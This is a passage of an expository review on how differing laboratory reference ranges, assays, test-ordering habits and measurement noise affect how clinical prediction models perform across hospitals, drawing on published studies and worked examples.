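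Reference ranges for haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, often differ between laboratories within a single region. Ahmad, Chin-Yee and colleagues (2024), in *Laboratory reference intervals influence referral patterns for hemoglobin abnormalities*, reviewed electronic referrals to blood specialists in London, Ontario. The attached reports used seven different ranges for women, with lower limits of 110, 115 or 120 g/L, and eight for men, with lower limits from 129 to 140 g/L. A woman's haemoglobin of 117 g/L would therefore be low under the 120 limit but normal under the other two.

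Doctors seemed to follow the local laboratory's lower limit for haemoglobin when referring patients for suspected anaemia. Women who were referred had an average haemoglobin of 109.1 g/L when the limit was 120 or more, and 101.6 when it was less. The gap for men was about 5 g/L. Only 17 women were in the group with a limit below 120, and the comparison assumes that the laboratories served similar patients. If the effect is real, the reference range influences which patients see a specialist, and so which have further tests and a recorded diagnosis for a model to learn from.

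Several countries have tried to set shared reference ranges for their laboratories. The UK's Pathology Harmony project relied largely on consensus among laboratories. In Australasia, *An update report on the harmonization of adult reference intervals in Australasia* (Koerbin and Sikaris) describes agreed ranges for 18 common chemistry tests, with albumin, urea and others proposed in 2017. The current tables from the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia (RCPA, 2026) also cover 18 tests, with separate ranges for children and adults. In Canada, a working group analysed two years of patient results for 16 tests from community laboratories in four provinces, then checked its proposed ranges on healthy adults at nine laboratories.

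National agreement has not made local ranges uniform. Awanui Labs' *Newsletter* (2025) describes a New Zealand laboratory network's continuing effort to align ranges among its own laboratories. AACB's *The Reference Interval Insight Challenge 2026* (2026) is a competition run by Australasian clinical biochemists in which laboratories judge from their own data whether the shared ranges for six tests, including calcium and urea, suit them. In Canada, University of Toronto's *Reference interval harmonization across GTA* describes significant unwarranted variation, even among laboratories that use the same method. *National Survey of Adult and Pediatric Reference Intervals in Clinical Laboratories* had earlier reported the same problem among laboratories using tests from the same manufacturer.

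According to ADLM, a society for laboratory medicine, a common reference range is appropriate only when methods give nearly the same results. Otherwise, one method may flag a sample as abnormal when another does not. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, both analysers used the same range for fibrinogen, a clotting protein, but the Stago machine read 15.8% higher, so some samples were high on one machine and normal on the other.

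### Two cases of scaling by the range

Ranges enter models in several ways. Some models use a flag, "high" or "low", instead of the number. Others divide a result by the upper limit of normal. APRI, a score that estimates liver scarring from two blood tests, uses AST, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release:

APRI = 100 × (AST / upper limit of normal for AST) / platelet count (10⁹/L)

A score above 1.5 suggests significant scarring. A patient with an AST of 60 U/L and a platelet count of 110 has a score of 1.36 if the laboratory's upper limit for AST is 40, but 1.60 if the limit is 34, as in the Croatian national range. Whether the scores should differ depends on why the limits differ. AST results vary with the temperature and chemistry of the assay, so laboratories may have good reasons for different limits.

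Suppose hospital A reports a result of 50 with an upper limit of 40, and hospital B tests the same blood.

| What differs at hospital B | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The assay reads 10% high, and the limit was set to match | 50/40 = 1.25 | 55/44 = 1.25 |
| Only the chosen limit differs | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/55 = 0.91 |
| The assay reads 10% high, and both hospitals share a limit | 50/40 = 1.25 | 55/40 = 1.38 |

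In the first row, scaling removes the difference between the raw numbers. In the second, the raw numbers agree, but scaling creates a false difference because the same result is above A's upper limit of normal and below B's. In the third, B's result is 10% too high with or without scaling.

The Nebraska and Dallas results come from the same specimens and include an approximate example of each case. The last two columns show the Dallas figure divided by the Nebraska figure, so 1 means perfect agreement.

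| Test | Nebraska result (upper limit) | Dallas result (upper limit) | Ratio of results | Ratio after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin I, pg/mL | 14 (21) | 44.1 (45) | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| Prothrombin time, s | 11.61 (13.7) | 13.44 (15.2) | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| D-dimer, ng/mL FEU | 279 (500) | 368 (500) | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Haemoglobin A1c, % | 5.92 (6.0) | 5.74 (5.7) | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Ammonia, μmol/L | 420 (32) | 425 (46) | 1.01 | 0.70 |

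Scaling results by each site's reference range removes most of the gap in prothrombin time. It also narrows the gap in troponin, but the scaled Dallas figure is still 47% higher than the Nebraska one. For ammonia, scaling increases the difference from 1% to 30%. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since Dallas treats children and its range may describe them. Flags for abnormal results are no safer to compare. Dallas flags its haemoglobin A1c figure as high and Nebraska does not, even though the Dallas figure is lower.

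Dividing results by the upper limit can also overcorrect. In Shenzhen, the upper limit for thrombin time, another clotting test, was 16.6 seconds on the Werfen analyser and 21 seconds on the Stago. A sample that measured 16.6 seconds on the Werfen would measure about 19.2 on the Stago, 16% higher. Dividing each result by its analyser's limit gives 1.00 and 0.92, which makes the Stago result 8% lower.

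Dividing by the upper limit removes only a multiplier. If an assay adds a constant, as the change of albumin dye roughly did, a better choice is the result's position within the range:

(result − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

If W = ψ + θX and the reference limits change in the same way, ψ and θ cancel and the two hospitals get the same standardized value. Cai and colleagues used zlog, a logarithmic version that places the limits at −1.96 and +1.96.

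No form of scaling removes noise. For the APTT, another clotting time, results from the two analysers differed by 16.6% on average. The typical zlog difference was only 0.09, so the reference ranges had accounted for nearly all of that gap. The analysers still disagreed on whether the result was normal in 38% of samples, because of scatter between samples, not the ranges. The rate is probably lower in ordinary patients, since Cai and colleagues deliberately included many samples near the limits.

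A developer who sees limits of 40 and 44 at two hospitals can't tell from the records which row of the table applies. Finding out requires either testing the same blood at both hospitals or learning which assays they use and finding an existing comparison of those assays.

### Laboratory values across countries, and the missing link to models

In 2020 the international consortium 4CE compared the results of 187,802 laboratory tests from 27,584 patients with COVID-19 at 96 hospitals in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Singapore. Each hospital converted its records to a common format, analysed them on its own computers and shared only summaries. At diagnosis, results differed as much between hospitals as between countries, so a model that accounted for the country would still have missed much of the variation.

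The comparison can't show where that variation came from, because the hospitals differed in their patients, admission rules and stage of the epidemic as well as their assays. A hospital that admitted only the sickest people would have had higher D-dimer results even with an identical analyser. Method comparisons avoid this problem by testing the same blood with each assay, but they include no prediction model and usually no record of what happened to the patients.

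Evidence about a model's performance across hospitals tends not to separate laboratory differences from other causes. Luu's review describes a model that predicts whether a test for a hormone linked to cancer will be abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.936 at the hospital that developed it, and 0.838 and 0.737 at two others. Luu presents this drop as an example of the effect of laboratory differences. They may well have contributed, but differences in the hospitals' patients and testing habits could also explain it. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) reviewed research on AI in clinical chemistry up to August 2026 in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, and wrote only that laboratory factors "may" affect whether a model transfers.

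A large difference between assays does not always make a model less accurate. A threefold difference in troponin has little effect on a model that gives troponin almost no weight, but a 10% difference in creatinine could matter if the model relies on creatinine and its users act on a fixed threshold. To measure the effect, researchers have to run the model on the altered values and compare its predictions with patients' outcomes.

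## Studies of test ordering in patient records

A patient record contains a test result only if someone decided to order the test, and that decision is informative too. Doctors may order a lactate test because a patient looks worse than an hour ago, because a sepsis protocol requires it, or because the ward takes everyone's blood in the morning. Researchers call this informative observation, meaning that whether, when and how often staff measure something gives information about the patient beyond the result itself.

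*Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* reports 2.86 lactate measurements per intensive care stay in MIMIC before the COVID-19 pandemic, with no value in 96% of patient-hours. In most hours, then, the only new lactate information for a model that updates its prediction hourly is that nobody measured it. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) describes an early warning system with a separate input for whether staff did each test, so the predicted risk can rise because staff are measuring more often. An alert triggered that way partly reflects a concern the doctor already had.

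### 272 tests at two Boston hospitals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well survival could be predicted from a test's result and from the fact and timing of its order. They used the records of 669,452 people who had visited either of two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006, as inpatients, outpatients or emergency patients. The outcome was whether a patient was alive three years after that year ended, and 95.0% were. The study covered 272 laboratory tests, each with results for at least 1,000 patients.

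The simplest model used age, sex, race and whether the patient had the test at all. Having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, including blood gases, tested patients were more likely to die than untested patients of the same age, sex and race. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, tested patients were more likely to live.

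For a second set of models, the researchers randomly picked one result for each patient and test, along with the previous result if there was one. They compared the results and their "high" or "low" flags with the timing of the tests, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval between the two tests. The white blood cell count, which often rises in infection, shows why timing matters. Each row below compares patients with a normal count at an unusual time to patients with an abnormal count at an ordinary time.

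| Timing compared | Three-year survival, normal count at the unusual time | Low count at the ordinary time | High count at the ordinary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am and 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day and at least a year since the last count | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a white cell count at 4 am unless the patient is in hospital and unwell, so the hour of the test is linked to survival even though the hour itself doesn't harm patients. Adjusting for whether the patient was an inpatient, an outpatient or in the emergency department explained some of this link, but not all of it.

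The researchers could build models from two consecutive results for 210 tests. For 36 of these, neither the results nor their timing predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the other 174 (68%, or 56% of all 210). A model with both did better than a model with either alone for 127 tests. The interval between tests was the best single predictor for 76 tests, the result for 56 and the hour of day for 47. For readmission within 30 days, timing was a better predictor than the results for 56 of 70 tests.

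These comparisons probably exaggerate what timing would add to a model used in practice. Each model used a single type of test and no diagnoses or drugs, and the patients ranged from people having check-ups to people in intensive care. The hour of a test therefore partly showed whether the patient was in hospital, which would add nothing to a model used only for inpatients. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple to isolate the two kinds of information. They also note that some substances vary naturally over the day, so the hour may reflect biology as well as hospital routine.

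### Sicker patients have fuller records

Researchers often restrict a study to patients with enough data, for example at least two creatinine results. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined which patients this selects. They sampled 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at a New York medical centre or one of two affiliated hospitals. They measured health by the anaesthetist's grade, from class 1 (healthy) to class 4 (a severe disease that constantly threatens life), and counted the days with laboratory results in the year before the anaesthetic.

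Class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many such days as class 1 patients (95% interval 4.41 to 5.77), after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. The figure was 3.38 for class 3 and 1.47 for class 2. The grade has the advantage of not depending only on the record, because anaesthetists also examine the patient and talk to relatives and other staff. But they do read the record, so a long list of tests may sometimes have raised the grade.

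The exceptions were 1,802 living organ donors and women with uncomplicated pregnancies. Nearly all were in class 1 or 2, yet they averaged 6.5 days with results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because prenatal care and donor assessment require tests even when no one suspects illness. A model that treats frequent testing as a sign of illness would be wrong about these patients, and would make more of these errors at a hospital with a large maternity unit.

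### Intensive care, where everyone is tested

Nearly all intensive care patients are very ill and have frequent blood tests, so a test order might be less informative there. In *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2019) studied 12 tests from the first 24 hours of intensive care for about 52,000 adults in MIMIC. For each test, they fitted one model that predicted death in hospital from the result alone, and a second that added the hour, the number of measurements and the time since admission.

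When the researchers compared the two models on held-out patients, the C-statistic rose significantly for nine of the 12 tests. It rose from 0.555 to 0.630 for glucose and from 0.620 to 0.671 for creatinine, but only from 0.590 to 0.594 for albumin.

In the intensive care units of a third hospital, patients tested between midnight and 6 am had the lowest mortality for ten of the 12 tests, including the white cell count. The earlier study, by contrast, had found that a 4 am white cell count was a bad sign across all patients at two Boston hospitals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that close monitoring at night catches deterioration early, and that doctors order fewer tests when they have stopped treating a dying patient. A simpler explanation, which the data can't rule out, is that intensive care units may take everyone's routine blood in the early morning, so a 4 am result would be ordinary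 and an evening result would be a sign of trouble. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hypothesize more generally that results are more likely to be abnormal at hours when testing is less common.

The number of tests also had no simple relationship with mortality. For creatinine, mortality was highest among patients with more than ten measurements in a day, but for glucose it was highest among patients who were not tested.

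How often staff measure a patient can vary with race and ethnicity, as well as with illness and routine. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* reports that Black and Hispanic patients in MIMIC had significantly fewer vital-sign measurements than white patients in their first 24 hours of intensive care, after adjustment for their health. A model that predicts lower risk for patients with fewer measurements would tend to underestimate the risk for these Black and Hispanic patients.

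### How much larger models draw on measurement patterns

Some developers now use these patterns deliberately. In *MILM* (2026), a language model predicts death in hospital from a list of observations, some of which give the time and type of test but not the result. The developers instruct it to consider which tests staff ordered, in what sequence and how often.

How much the timing and frequency of measurements improve a model depends on its other inputs. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on one group of MIMIC patients and tested them on later patients from the same hospital. Using the latest value of each measurement gave a C-statistic of 0.849. Adding trends and variability raised it to 0.870, and then adding the timing and frequency of measurements raised it only to 0.876. This last gain did not clearly carry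 over to 204 other hospitals. Adding timing to a single glucose result had produced a gain more than ten times as large.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, compared a model that used test results with one that did not. The full model used laboratory tests from 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital to predict which complications doctors would record within two years, and its average C-statistic was 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649. Guessing would score 0.5, so the second model achieved about 64% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

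Lübberstedt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their model relies on the test results. The C-statistic fell to 0.57 when they shuffled which test each value belonged to but left the amount of testing unchanged. They also note that laboratories run many tests as fixed panels. A sodium result usually means that someone ordered a metabolic panel, and is weak evidence that anyone suspected a sodium problem. They limited the model to 39 such routine tests and filled in every missing value, so its inputs did not show which tests a doctor had chosen. A model that included individually ordered tests, such as lactate, would have more information about those choices.

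A model can rely heavily on measurement patterns even when they add little accuracy. Very sick patients tend to have high lactate values and many lactate tests, so a model may divide its weight between the value and the count. Leaving out the count would have barely reduced accuracy at the first hospital, but keeping it can distort predictions at another where the count has a different meaning.

### The same patients under two ordering habits

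Suppose two hospitals have identical groups of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 die. At each hospital, 150 patients have a true lactate above 2 mmol/L, and 35 of them die. Doctors at hospital A order a lactate test when they are suspicious, while hospital B has a protocol that requires the test for most admissions.

| | Hospital A, on suspicion | Hospital B, by protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 200 | 900 |
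| Deaths among tested patients | 40 (20%) | 48 (5.3%) |
| Deaths among untested patients | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Recorded lactates above 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 145 of 900 (16%) |
| Deaths among patients with a recorded lactate above 2 | 32 of 120 (27%) | 34 of 145 (23%) |
| Deaths among patients with a recorded lactate of 2 or below | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 755 (1.9%) |

A model built at hospital A that used only whether the test was ordered would give every tested patient a 20% risk of death and everyone else 1.25%. At hospital B it would predict 181 deaths instead of 50. Its C-statistic would fall from 0.82 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, because B tests almost everyone. A model built at B would predict too few deaths at A (27).

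Using only the test results, and not whether the test was ordered, doesn't remove the difference between the hospitals. A developer who compared the recorded lactates would think that A's patients were much sicker, because 60% of results are high at A and 16% at B. A high result carries a similar risk at both hospitals, but a normal result carries a 10% risk at A and a 1.9% risk at B, because a patient tested at A had already worried a doctor enough to order the test.

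### The curse of knowing

A model may also change test ordering at the hospital that built it. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this the curse of knowing. In the example, a family doctor measures cholesterol only in patients who might be at risk of heart disease. Patients without a measurement are mostly at low risk, so a model can treat a missing measurement as a favourable sign. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may measure it in patients they would previously have left untested, which would change what a missing measurement means.

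Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients whose risk depended on one factor that doctors could measure and another that was not recorded. The simulated doctors measured the first factor in about half the patients, more often when either factor was high. A model with an input showing whether the measurement was missing did better than one built on complete data, because the decision to measure partly indicated the level of the unrecorded factor.

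Groenwold then kept the model the same and changed which patients doctors measured. When they measured everyone, calibration was poor because the model predicted each patient's risk as if a doctor had singled that patient out for measurement. When they measured a random half, the model ranked patients poorly. When they measured nobody, the model gave every patient the same risk.

In the lactate example, if doctors at hospital A began ordering lactate for 600 patients instead of 200 so that the model could score them properly, it would predict 125 deaths, but the number of actual deaths would remain 50.

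Groenwold expects the effect to depend on how the model reaches doctors. A printed score chart lists its inputs, so ordering will probably change. With software that flags high-risk patients, doctors may not know which inputs it uses and may go on ordering as before. One set of artificial data supports this argument, but it does not show how often real doctors respond this way. Ordering can also change for other reasons, as lactate testing did in the United States after the SEP-1 sepsis rules.

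### What one hospital system's records leave open

The researchers disagree about how far their findings extend. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model using the timing of tests might be useful only at their two hospitals. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordering habits differ between hospitals, but believe that test orders will add information whatever the local habit. The lactate example shows how both can be right. Tested patients die more often than untested ones at both hospitals, so a model fitted at either would gain from knowing whether the test was ordered. But they die 16 times as often at A and 2.7 times as often at B, so the weight that a model fitted at one hospital gives to the order would not suit the other.

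Records from one system can't show how much weight a model should give test ordering at a new hospital, because they include the order but seldom the reason for it. Repeated oxygen measurements may mean that a patient's lungs are failing, or only that the unit checks everyone on a ventilator. Two hospitals could order the same number of tests per patient for quite different reasons. Test counts may also be incomplete. Rusanov and colleagues used records from a referral centre, which probably didn't include tests that many patients had had elsewhere. They expected that results might differ in a system that provides most of its patients' care.

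Agniel and colleagues combined the records of two hospitals, so their survival figures for a 4 am blood count are averages over both and do not show how the hospitals differ. *Informative missingness* (2023) examined patterns in which laboratory tests were missing from the records of 69,939 patients with COVID-19 at 15 sites in three countries. Data of that kind can show whether ordering habits differ between places, but not how much the differences affect a model's accuracy.

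## Experiments that change the inputs of a model on real patient data

When a model does worse at a second hospital, the patients, testing habits and laboratory usually all differ from those at the first. Researchers can isolate the effect of measurement by experimenting on existing records. For one group of patients, they change the version of an input or the number of results that the model receives, then compare its predictions before and after. The patients and their outcomes stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the change in measurement.

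### Two measurements of the same patients

Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, used three groups of patients whose records held two versions of the same input. They fitted a logistic regression with one version, applied it to the same patients with the other, and then did the reverse. They compared nine pairs of versions in four models. Two predict whether an ovarian mass is cancerous. Another predicts whether a patient with colorectal cancer carries the mutations behind Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. The last predicts whether a woman has an ongoing pregnancy in the womb. Each comparison used 500 random resamples of the patients to correct for overfitting.

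Across all 18 comparisons, the calibration intercept ranged from −0.70 to 1.43 and the slope from 0.50 to 1.67. The C-statistic never changed by more than about 0.08. The table shows seven of the comparisons.

| Model (patients) | Built with | Used with | Intercept | Slope | Change in C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer (5,914) | Largest tumour diameter | Mean tumour diameter | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
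| Ovarian cancer | Diameter of solid part, capped at 50 mm | The same, uncapped | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.009 |
| Lynch syndrome (19,866) | Colorectal cancer in close and more distant relatives | Close relatives only | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.007 |
| Pregnancy (75) | Hormone level in serum | Hormone level in urine | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.080 |
| Pregnancy | Hormone level in urine | Hormone level in serum | 1.43 | 1.67 | +0.083 |
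| Pregnancy | Serum, first test kit | Serum, second test kit | 0.05 | 1.01 | +0.013 |
| Pregnancy | Serum, second test kit | Serum, first test kit | 0.05 | 0.86 | −0.014 |

An input can also change without any change of instrument. The ovarian model counts any solid part wider than 50 mm as 50 mm. If a hospital's software leaves out that step, the true odds of cancer are 36% lower than the model predicts, and its predictions are too extreme. A model both built and used with uncapped diameters had a C-statistic of 0.94, the same as the original, so the harm came from the mismatch between the diameters used to build the model and those entered later, not from uncapped diameters themselves.

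The pregnancy model has only two inputs, the level of the hormone hCG when the woman arrives and the ratio of the level 48 hours later to that first level. Both come from the same test, so switching from serum to urine changes both inputs. Urine readings also varied more from woman to woman. When the model built on serum was used on urine, the true odds were half the predicted odds and the calibration slope was 0.50. When the model built on urine was used on serum, the C-statistic rose, but the true odds were about four times the predicted odds. The simulations of measurement noise had shown the same pattern. Refitting would help only in part, since a model both built and used on urine had a C-statistic of 0.81, against 0.90 for serum.

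The two serum kits gave almost interchangeable results, with a correlation of 0.98 for the first hormone level. However, with only 75 women, the 95% interval for the slope of 1.01 ran from 0.48 to 1.78, so a serious calibration error remains possible. A high correlation also does not guarantee agreement. The two versions of family history had a correlation of 0.90, yet the true odds of a mutation were 1.5 times the predicted odds, because counting fewer relatives lowers nearly everyone's score.

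Luijken and colleagues found that calibration worsened more when the altered input was strongly related to the outcome and when the two versions of that input were less closely correlated. Ridge regression, which shrinks a model's weights to guard against overfitting, did not prevent the miscalibration. The researchers changed one input at a time and expected discrimination to worsen more if several changed together.

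### Errors that laboratory standards allow

Laboratory scientists have run experiments to test whether measurement errors that their profession considers acceptable would disrupt a model's predictions. The profession sets limits on these errors, often based on how much test results vary naturally within and between people.

Yesil, Talli and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, changed the inputs of a sepsis model in Padua, Italy. The inputs were blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR), the speed at which red cells settle in a tube, which rises with inflammation. The data came from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness. The researchers shifted the white cell count by up to 7.7%, the platelet count by up to 6.7% and the ESR by up to 31.6%, in 26 combinations. The AUROC was 90.6%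 with the original data and 87.8% in the worst combination, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The study was too small to rule out a real loss, as the interval around the original AUROC ran from 80.6% to 98.7%. The choice of patients also made the task easy, because outpatients and acutely ill inpatients mostly differ so much that a small shift would move few of them across the dividing line. A shift that affects every patient alike also hardly changes the AUROC.

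Andersen, Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables*, studied the MELD liver score, which combines bilirubin, creatinine and INR. They took 6,093 consecutive scores and added random error to the three inputs, of the size classed as desirable in laboratory standards. This changed only 0.92% of the scores by one point or more, compared with 3.26% in an artificial data set built as a worst case. However, 5.5% of the real scores changed risk category, because a fraction of a point can move a patient who is near a boundary. The actual error in their own laboratory had less effect. They judged the standards acceptable for every use of the score.

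Real laboratories differ by much more. Lisman, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2008), in *Interlaboratory variability in assessment of the model of end-stage liver disease score*, sent blood samples from 15 patients on a transplant waiting list to seven European laboratories. The highest and lowest MELD scores for the same patient differed by 4.8 points on average. Bilirubin accounted for at most 1 point, creatinine for up to 3, and the INR for between 2 and 12.

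The two results are compatible. Under the original MELD formula, the INR must be about 9% higher to add one point, and random error within a good laboratory is seldom that large. A 12-point gap means that one laboratory's INR was nearly three times another's. Lisman and colleagues found much smaller differences in the INR among patients taking anticoagulants. Simulating permitted error is therefore of little use for checking whether two transplant centres' scores match. Neither study tested how well the altered scores predicted death.

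Risk categories also changed little when one study repeated tests on the same equipment. In *Analytical validation of a multi-biomarker algorithmic test* (2021), the developers of a commercial score for the risk of kidney decline ran ten patients' samples 20 times each. Only four of the 200 runs put a patient in a different risk category from that patient's average. This experiment measured only the noise of a single assay.

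### A score steadier than its ingredients

Primary aldosteronism is a disorder in which the adrenal glands make too much aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure. One model diagnoses it from seven steroids in a patient's plasma. In *Robustness of steroidomics-based machine learning for diagnosis of primary aldosteronism*, Eisenhofer, Peitzsch and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of the model's score in three ways.

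In repeated tests of pooled plasma, the steroid measurements varied by 12.0% on average between runs, and the score by 2.5%. In blood taken from 77 patients on three different days, aldosterone varied by 38% within the same person and the ratio of aldosterone to renin, a standard screening test, by 46%, but the score varied by only 7%. Two laboratories also analysed duplicates of 47 samples, and their scores agreed closely, with negligible bias.

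Averaging explains part of this. If seven steroids had equal weight and independent errors of 12%, the error in their average would be 12% / √7, or 4.5%. The scale of the score may explain the rest. A probability near 100% can hardly rise, and it falls very little when the inputs change slightly, so scores are stable for patients whose diagnosis is clear. The diagnosis could change for patients with a probability near 50%, but an average over all patients can hide changes in their scores. Averaging the steroids would not reduce the error if a second laboratory's calibration made all seven read 15% high.

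### Variation within one person

A patient's blood test results vary from day to day even when their health does not change. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2023), in *Everything is Varied*, tested how this variation affects models that detect COVID-19 from age, sex and 18 routine blood tests. They used data from 1,422 emergency patients at two Italian hospitals, 53% of whom had COVID-19. They trained seven common kinds of model on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the other third, once with the original results and once with random noise added. They repeated this 100 times.

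All seven models did worse on the noisy results than on the original ones. The best AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.69, and the best accuracy fell from 80% to about 50%. The models still ranked patients better than chance, but an accuracy of 50% is no better than calling everyone positive, so the cut-off no longer suited the scores.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.69 is surprisingly large for ordinary biological variation. In a model with one normally distributed input, it would need noise with about twice the spread of the patients' own values. The paper's noise formula may explain the size of the fall. The standard deviation of the noise should be the test's percentage variation multiplied by the result, but the printed formula uses that product as the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. For a calcium result of 2.2 with a combined variation of 3.5%, the standard deviation should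 be about 0.08. The printed formula gives 0.28, which is more than the 0.17 by which calcium differs between patients. For tests with large numerical values, such as the enzyme LDH, the formula gives too little noise. If the software followed the printed formula, the experiment exaggerates the harm from noise in some inputs and understates it for others.

Campagner and colleagues checked that the noise left the overall distribution of four important blood tests unchanged, but calcium was not one of them. The original results also already contained each patient's natural variation, since every patient's blood was taken on a particular day. The noise therefore added a second round of variation to the test data that the training data did not have.

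Training on noisy data restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. After the researchers gave the models 100 noisy copies of each training patient, the best AUROC on noisy test results was 0.86. This is a best case, because the training and test noise came from the same formula, and a hospital rarely knows so exactly how its data will vary. In the formula, the share of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, varies from day to day by 14.6% in patients without COVID-19 and by 1.4% in patients with it. The retrained models could have learned to use this difference as a clue to the diagnosis.

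### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how much each one changed the inputs. Among Campagner's patients, the white cell count averaged 8.65 with a standard deviation of 4.77, so the largest shift in the Padua experiment, 7.7%, would amount to 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from serum to urine raised the pregnancy hormone values by 1.1 standard deviations on the scale the model uses and also widened their spread.

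The number of inputs also matters, or more precisely the number that are wrong at the same time. In a 12-input ovarian model, the other 11 inputs dilute the effect of altering one measurement. The pregnancy model had no unaltered inputs to offset the change. MELD has three inputs, but in advanced liver disease the least comparable of them has a large weight.

The choice of performance measure can determine the conclusion. In the ovarian and Lynch syndrome comparisons, the C-statistic always changed by less than 0.01, but the true odds ranged from 36% below the predicted odds to 51% above them, enough to change decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. The sepsis and COVID-19 experiments measured discrimination and classification, so the stable AUROC in Padua doesn't rule out predicted risks that were too high or too low throughout.

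### Removing measurements from intensive care records

Changing how often staff measure a patient requires a different kind of experiment. Pike studied models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, in patients who stayed at least that long. The models used a series of input sets, each adding to the one before.

| Set | Inputs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | Basic patient details and the latest values of six measurements |
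| Snapshot | 42 | Latest values of other measurements, urine output, ventilation |
| Trajectory | 326 | Severity, trends and variability over the 48 hours |
| Pattern | 510 | How often and when staff took measurements |
| Full | 915 | Further summaries of both kinds |

Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at the 204 eICU hospitals. The eICU test left out ventilation because the two databases did not define comparably when a patient was on a ventilator. Every set of inputs left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, because of differences in coding. The experiment therefore excluded some of the inputs most likely to cause problems when a model is used at another hospital.

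The main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model predicts a 20% risk of death, the patient adds 1.61 to the sum if they die and 0.22 if they survive. Lower is better, and poor ranking and poor calibration both raise it. Giving every eICU patient the average risk of 12.3% would give a log loss of 0.373.

| Model | Later patients, same hospital | 204 other hospitals |
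|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| Trajectory | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| Pattern | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Trends and variability helped in both places. Among the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths to evaluate separately, the trajectory model did better than the snapshot model in 91%. At the other hospitals, the pattern model was slightly worse than the trajectory model on average, by 0.001, with an interval that included zero. When each hospital was weighted equally, it was worse by 0.003 and the interval excluded zero. The pattern model did better in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals, so whether it helped depended heavily on the hospital.

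The result held when Pike retrained both models on 30 resamples of the Boston patients. The pattern model did better at the eICU hospitals in only 11 of the 30, while trajectories did better than snapshots in all of them.

### The same number of measurements at different times

To test whether the timing of measurements matters apart from how many there are, Pike kept about a quarter of each eICU patient's measurements, chosen in different ways, without retraining the models. Spreading the retained measurements across the 48 hours, instead of picking them at random, lowered the log loss of the trajectory model by 0.007 and that of the pattern model by 0.043. The reduction for the pattern model is about three times the improvement from adding trajectories to a snapshot. Keeping mostly the latest measurements also helped the pattern model, but not the trajectory model.

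Deleting the final 12 hours of measurements was worse than deleting the same number at random, by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.032 for the pattern model. Deleting the final hours removes recent values from both models. It also changes the inputs that record when staff last measured something, and only the pattern model has many of those. The two kinds of deletion also remove different medical information, so the whole effect can't be attributed to timing.

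### Training on many hospitals

Measurement patterns transferred much better in the opposite direction. When Pike trained the models on eICU patients, the pattern model beat the trajectory model by 0.004 at eICU hospitals that had supplied no training data, and by 0.005 and 0.004 on the earlier and later Boston patients. The pattern model still did better in Boston when trained on only 7,762 patients, the size of the original training set. Adding the 21,682 later Boston patients to the original training set brought no clear benefit at the eICU hospitals.

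Pike's explanation is that data from many hospitals include many measuring habits, so a model trained on them relies less on any one habit. The invented lactate example shows how this could work. Fifty patients die at each hospital, but a model built at A from test orders alone predicts 181 deaths at B. One built on both hospitals' records would give tested patients an 8% risk and untested patients 1.3%, and so predict 73 deaths at B and 27 at A. Both predictions are wrong, but the one for B is much closer than that of the model built at A.

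This remains a hypothesis because the databases differ in their patients, clinical practices and definitions as well as in their number of hospitals, and Pike could not separate these influences.

### Partial recovery by retraining or recalibration

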